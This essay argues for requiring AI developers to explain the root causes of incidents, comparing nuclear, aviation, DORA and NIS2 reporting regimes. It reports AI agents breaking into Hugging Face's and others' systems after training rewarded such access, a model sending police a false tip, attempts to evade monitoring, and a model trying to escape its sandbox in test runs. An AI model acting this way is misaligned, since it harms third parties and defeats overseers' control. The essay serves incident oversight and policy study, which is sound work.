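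In 2014 the experimental spaceplane SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing its co-pilot. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that he had unlocked the movable tail too early, but its statement of probable cause began with the builder's failure to protect the craft against a single human error. A company writing its own report might have named only the co-pilot's mistake.

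CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommended a similar independent board to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. The board would have to work much faster than the NTSB. An air accident report is still useful after a year because aircraft of one type fly for decades, but by then an AI developer may have replaced the model involved several times. Air accident investigators can also draw on a mature science of how metal breaks and wings stall, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a reward in training leads a model to attack a third party's server.

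European finance has the strictest timetable. Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in the financial sector, a bank must notify its supervisor of a major IT incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours, and a final report within another month. The final report is due when the root cause analysis is complete, "regardless of whether mitigation measures have already been implemented". Under the Code of Practice for AI, by contrast, the final deadline depends on when the developer has adopted its measures, not on whether it has found the cause.

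NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services such as energy and transport, requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The final report must state the "type of threat or root cause" that probably triggered the incident. The word "or" weakens the duty, because a company could write "ransomware" without saying why it got in.

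Both European laws mainly concern companies whose own services have failed, so after an attack like July's they require an explanation from the victim rather than the developer of the agents. NIST has noticed a similar gap in its own guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may split its advice into one part on cyberattacks involving AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

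| Rules | Who states the cause | By when | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, section 50.73 | The plant's operator, if it knows | 60 days after discovery | The NRC, which has inspectors at the plants |
| Aviation, Annex 13 | An independent state investigator | 12 months after the accident, if possible | Other states involved, which can comment on the draft |
| DORA | The financial company | One month after the intermediate report | Its financial supervisor |
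| NIS2 | The company, or it names the type of threat | One month after the 72-hour notification | The national cybersecurity authority |
| EU Code of Practice for AI | The developer, if it has signed | 60 days after it resolves the incident | The AI Office |
| US federal practices for AI | The developer, voluntarily | No legal deadline | Nobody has to |
| California, New York and Illinois | Nobody has to | No deadline | Nobody has to |

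OpenAI published its long explanation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 38 days after tracing the attack to its agents. The nuclear rule would have given it until 17 September, and DORA and NIS2 until about 22 August. These deadlines seem realistic for a company with OpenAI's resources. They would have changed little in this case, but they could matter a great deal when a developer doesn't want to explain what happened.

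### When nobody knows the cause yet

AI incidents can be hard to reproduce. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop said that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which complicates investigations. Anthropic has not found a definitive root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. A developer that has to report a cause by a deadline, but has no firm answer, might present a guess as a finding.

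The nuclear rule deals with this by requiring the cause only "if known", and NIS2 by accepting a likely one. But a company that never looked for the cause could also rely on that wording. A developer that reports an unknown cause should therefore have to describe what it searched and which experiments it ran. It also needs to keep the evidence. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the federal practices recommend that developers preserve model weights and test environments as far as an investigation requires, so that someone can run further experiments later.

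An early explanation can also be wrong. If the law had set a one-month deadline, Anthropic would probably have filed the explanation of its breaches that it gave in July and withdrew in September. Another developer relying on that report would have checked its network settings and had little reason to examine its models' reasoning. The report would still have been useful, provided that the law required Anthropic to correct it, which the American states' laws do not.

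A related worry is that developers will hold back their first warning until they can explain the failure, much as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal. Other industries avoid this by separating the warning from the explanation. A nuclear operator must telephone the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, long before its written report is due, and NIS2 does not require the first warning to include a root cause. Arnold and Llerena suggest the same for AI. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the developer would send a simple notice first and the details after resolving it, or earlier if officials asked.

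Reporting deadlines cannot speed up discovery. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic told the police in early October, so even a strict deadline would have saved only a few days. A duty to explain the failure might help more in the long run, because Anthropic would have to say why its monitoring missed the tip for ten weeks.

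### Would the duty discourage testing?

A developer that tests more will find more failures and have more to explain. If explaining them is burdensome, it could run fewer tests, choose tests its models will probably pass, or stop rereading old transcripts. Anthropic found its fourth breach while gathering records for outside investigators, and a cautious lawyer might advise another company not to gather such records.

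Nuclear plants cannot avoid reports by testing less, because their licences require them to test safety systems on a schedule. European law offers some of the same protection, since the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The American state laws set no minimum amount of testing, so the objection is more serious there.

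Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for this reason. They also suggest periodic reports, which would remove the incentive to rush assessments just before a release. Companies could also anonymise and aggregate some of their findings in these reports, so that looking for problems would not harm them. Anonymity would suit minor findings, but after a serious failure a regulator needs to know which company is reporting so that it can check the explanation against the company's records and notice repeated failures there.

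Compulsory reporting could help the more diligent developers. Arnold and Llerena note that while disclosure is voluntary, a company that explains itself attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. OpenAI disclosed that it had rewarded agents for breaking into places they should not have reached, which critics could then hold against it. Google has disclosed much less that critics could use.

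### Secrets, attackers and agent traces

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants much more than a confidential report. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* reports that in July he asked OpenAI to publish the traces of the agents that had attacked his company so that "the entire research community" could study them. He later argued that the law should require developers to publish traces after any such attack. He told CBS that traces show "what the engineers asked the agents, and then what steps the agents took". The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* reports that he thinks investigators could use them to tell a human error from a fault in the system or the model.

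The METR and Redwood investigation supports Delangue, because only the agents' transcripts allowed outsiders to challenge OpenAI's account of the motive. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that some security researchers blamed the breach on a badly isolated test environment. They could have checked that claim against the transcripts. But transcripts contain no direct evidence about training, so Delangue's rule would reveal a great deal about what happened in July and leave out training, the cause most likely to matter next time.

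Publication also carries risks. Jacobs notes that it would probably expose how OpenAI's systems behave with their safeguards loosened. Clubic writes that published logs would give every security team an instruction manual for the attack, which criminals could also read. The agents had also shared other people's working logins, which someone would have to find and remove before publication.

Aviation is less open than the popular comparison with black boxes suggests. American law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, although the board must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a regulator or outside investigator would receive the full traces, and the public would see the extracts that support the stated cause.

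This would protect most secrets, but other developers would then depend on the regulator to recognise what they needed and pass it on. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies, and point out that the AI Act allows the EU to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement. Without such arrangements, other countries might not learn of a cause that OpenAI reported to the EU.

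### Candour and liability

A good causal report describes what failed, who knew about it and when. Hoefer observes that such a report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. This makes a detailed report legally risky for OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that fifteen American states have told the company to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general has sent it a subpoena. A lawyer could reasonably advise a company in that position to write the shortest report the law allows.

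One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who report from some legal consequences. GovAI recommends trying this to encourage candid, early reports. An older proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would combine safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The difficulty is deciding exactly what the law should protect.

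NIS2 gives reporting companies very little protection. It provides that the "mere act of notification" shall not increase a company's liability, but an opponent may still be able to use what the report contains.

American law goes further for air accidents. Nobody may use the NTSB's accident report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a civil suit for damages. An injured passenger can still use the investigators' factual reports but has to prove the cause separately.

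Pilots can also send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the scheme for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The scheme appeals to pilots partly because NASA does not regulate them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists whether reports should go to a regulator or another agency among the choices that designers of an AI reporting system would face.

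The NTSB rule looks like the best starting point for AI, because it protects the analysis but not the facts. But the NTSB writes its own reports, while under the proposal the developer would write them, so a developer could put an embarrassing email into its analysis and then claim that the email was protected. The law would therefore have to deny protection to documents that existed before the analysis, and withdraw it from anyone who left out something important. Cruise would have lost the protection because it omitted the dragging.

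A safe harbour would also bind only the authority that granted it. If California promised not to use a developer's explanation against it, the European Commission could still fine the developer and federal prosecutors could still bring charges. A company that operates in many jurisdictions might therefore keep writing its explanations with the strictest authority in mind.

### Tens of thousands of events

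OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, from attempts to evade monitoring to the hijacking of websites, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If they sent the AI Office 30,000 explanations that each took an hour to read, its 40 safety staff would spend 20 weeks doing nothing else. Serious cases would be easy to miss among the trivial ones.

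Most of these events probably do not need a separate explanation. Asianet Newsable also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. In 10,000 runs that would be 150 attempts, and one good analysis of the model might explain nearly all of them. American nuclear plants are likewise allowed to combine related failures with a common cause in one report. But the developer would decide which events belong together, and could hide a serious attack in a group of harmless probes. The developer should therefore have to list separately every case in which an agent reached an outside system.

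That list would be much shorter. TechRadar's article, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and puts the true number at more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. His count is informal, and his company sells security services. But even several times as many full reports would be manageable. The NRC receives a few hundred reports from nuclear plants in a typical year.

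### What GovAI and LawAI would change

GovAI makes seven recommendations, several of which answer the objections above:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing agents to the companies that run them.
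5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

None of the seven simply requires the developer to state the cause. In the worst cases, an independent investigator would look for it, as in aviation, so the finding wouldn't depend on the company's own judgement. In less serious cases, the developer's plan would have to be based on some idea of the cause, but a company could submit another list of repairs as its plan. Requiring developers to link each repair to a cause would prevent that.

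Arnold and Llerena, at LawAI, would have developers file many more reports, with less detail in each. Developers would disclose unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security, even if nobody was harmed. More demanding disclosures would be required only for the narrower categories in today's laws. Agencies could revise the list as they learned which events mattered, and could investigate when a short report was not enough.

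The two proposals fit together quite well. A regulator could use the short reports to decide which failures deserved a full explanation, and save independent investigations for the few that neither the developer nor the regulator's staff could explain. Both proposals would have to cover models before release to work. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI in the same class of security-critical activities as nuclear power and aviation, but its compulsory regime is for incidents after deployment, so it would have missed the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

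### The case for leaving it voluntary

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks existing law is enough. He called a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development a "distraction". If AI experiments have become unsafe, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", and companies whose agents go rogue may already face civil and criminal liability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Applied to reporting, his argument would be that the risk of lawsuits and prosecution already gives companies enough reason to find and remove the cause of a failure.

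The liability argument is sound where a victim knows who caused the harm and can prove it. Hugging Face and Services Australia both had to learn who was responsible from OpenAI. A near miss leaves no victim who could sue. Liability may also give a company a reason to find the cause and keep it secret, which would not help other developers with the same problem.

Neely makes a more hopeful case for waiting. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published accounts of the October incident although no law required it, and Trajectory admitted that a manager's medical leave had left a gap in oversight. He compares these voluntary accounts to the safety standards that Lloyd's Register and Underwriters Laboratories, with money from insurers, set for shipping and electricity long before governments did. He thinks regulation works best when it codifies practices that have already succeeded.

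He concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. He thinks each behaved well because it knew the other would publish. Epoch had detected the agents and was willing to write about them, whereas the three companies that Gemini entered did not publicise what happened. Voluntary openness seems to work when the victim is an AI research group with its own website and an interest in the subject, but few victims fit that description.

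Industry bodies put more weight on getting information to people who can act on it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an association of leading developers, calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share exploitable flaws, threats to their models and worrying capabilities with one another. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the companies use this agreement. The agreement's categories would easily cover a flaw in a package store, but they are a poorer fit for a mistake in how a company rewards its models, which competitors may also be reluctant to discuss.

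Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to concentrating power in one regulator. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for a single licensing body, which would also face political pressure from all sides. He would rather have private organisations do much of the work of verifying safety claims. He was writing about licensing, not incident reports, but his approach is compatible with a duty to state causes if an accredited private body checks them. That body would still need access to the developer's records, which a company might refuse without a law.

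Duplication is a more practical complaint. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a comparable federal agreement. If a company has to explain the same failure to the EU, three states and several federal agencies, its engineers will spend time on paperwork that they need for the investigation. States could avoid this by accepting a copy of the EU report. They would also learn more than their own forms require, because the EU report must eventually contain a root cause analysis.

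The federal government is divided. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, as Hoefer reports, while guidance from NIST and the other agencies remained voluntary. President Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto a new law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin nevertheless sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could win large majorities from both parties in the Congress elected in November 2026. Such a requirement might not require developers to explain what caused an incident.

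### Is learning from failure good enough?

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He attacks the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, finding out what goes wrong and improving them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends this as the way to make the next system safe, because a company can learn from how people use the current one. Robinson argues that the approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these become more dangerous as the models become more capable. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as wanting "something much closer to perfection the first time".

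If he is right, even an excellent report on causes may come too late, because a regulator who can learn from a stolen password perhaps could not learn from a permanent loss of control. Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

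But those industries plan carefully partly because they have studied so many failures. An engineer deciding which safeguards to duplicate needs to know which ones have failed before and why. Nobody passed on the lesson of Davis-Besse, which did little damage, and the industry had to learn it from the far more damaging accident at Three Mile Island. Robinson's criticism is therefore a good reason to require an explanation even when no serious harm has occurred, which most of the present definitions don't do. Under the proposal, OpenAI would have owed an explanation of the Artifactory takeover it discovered on 4 July, a week before its agents broke into Hugging Face.
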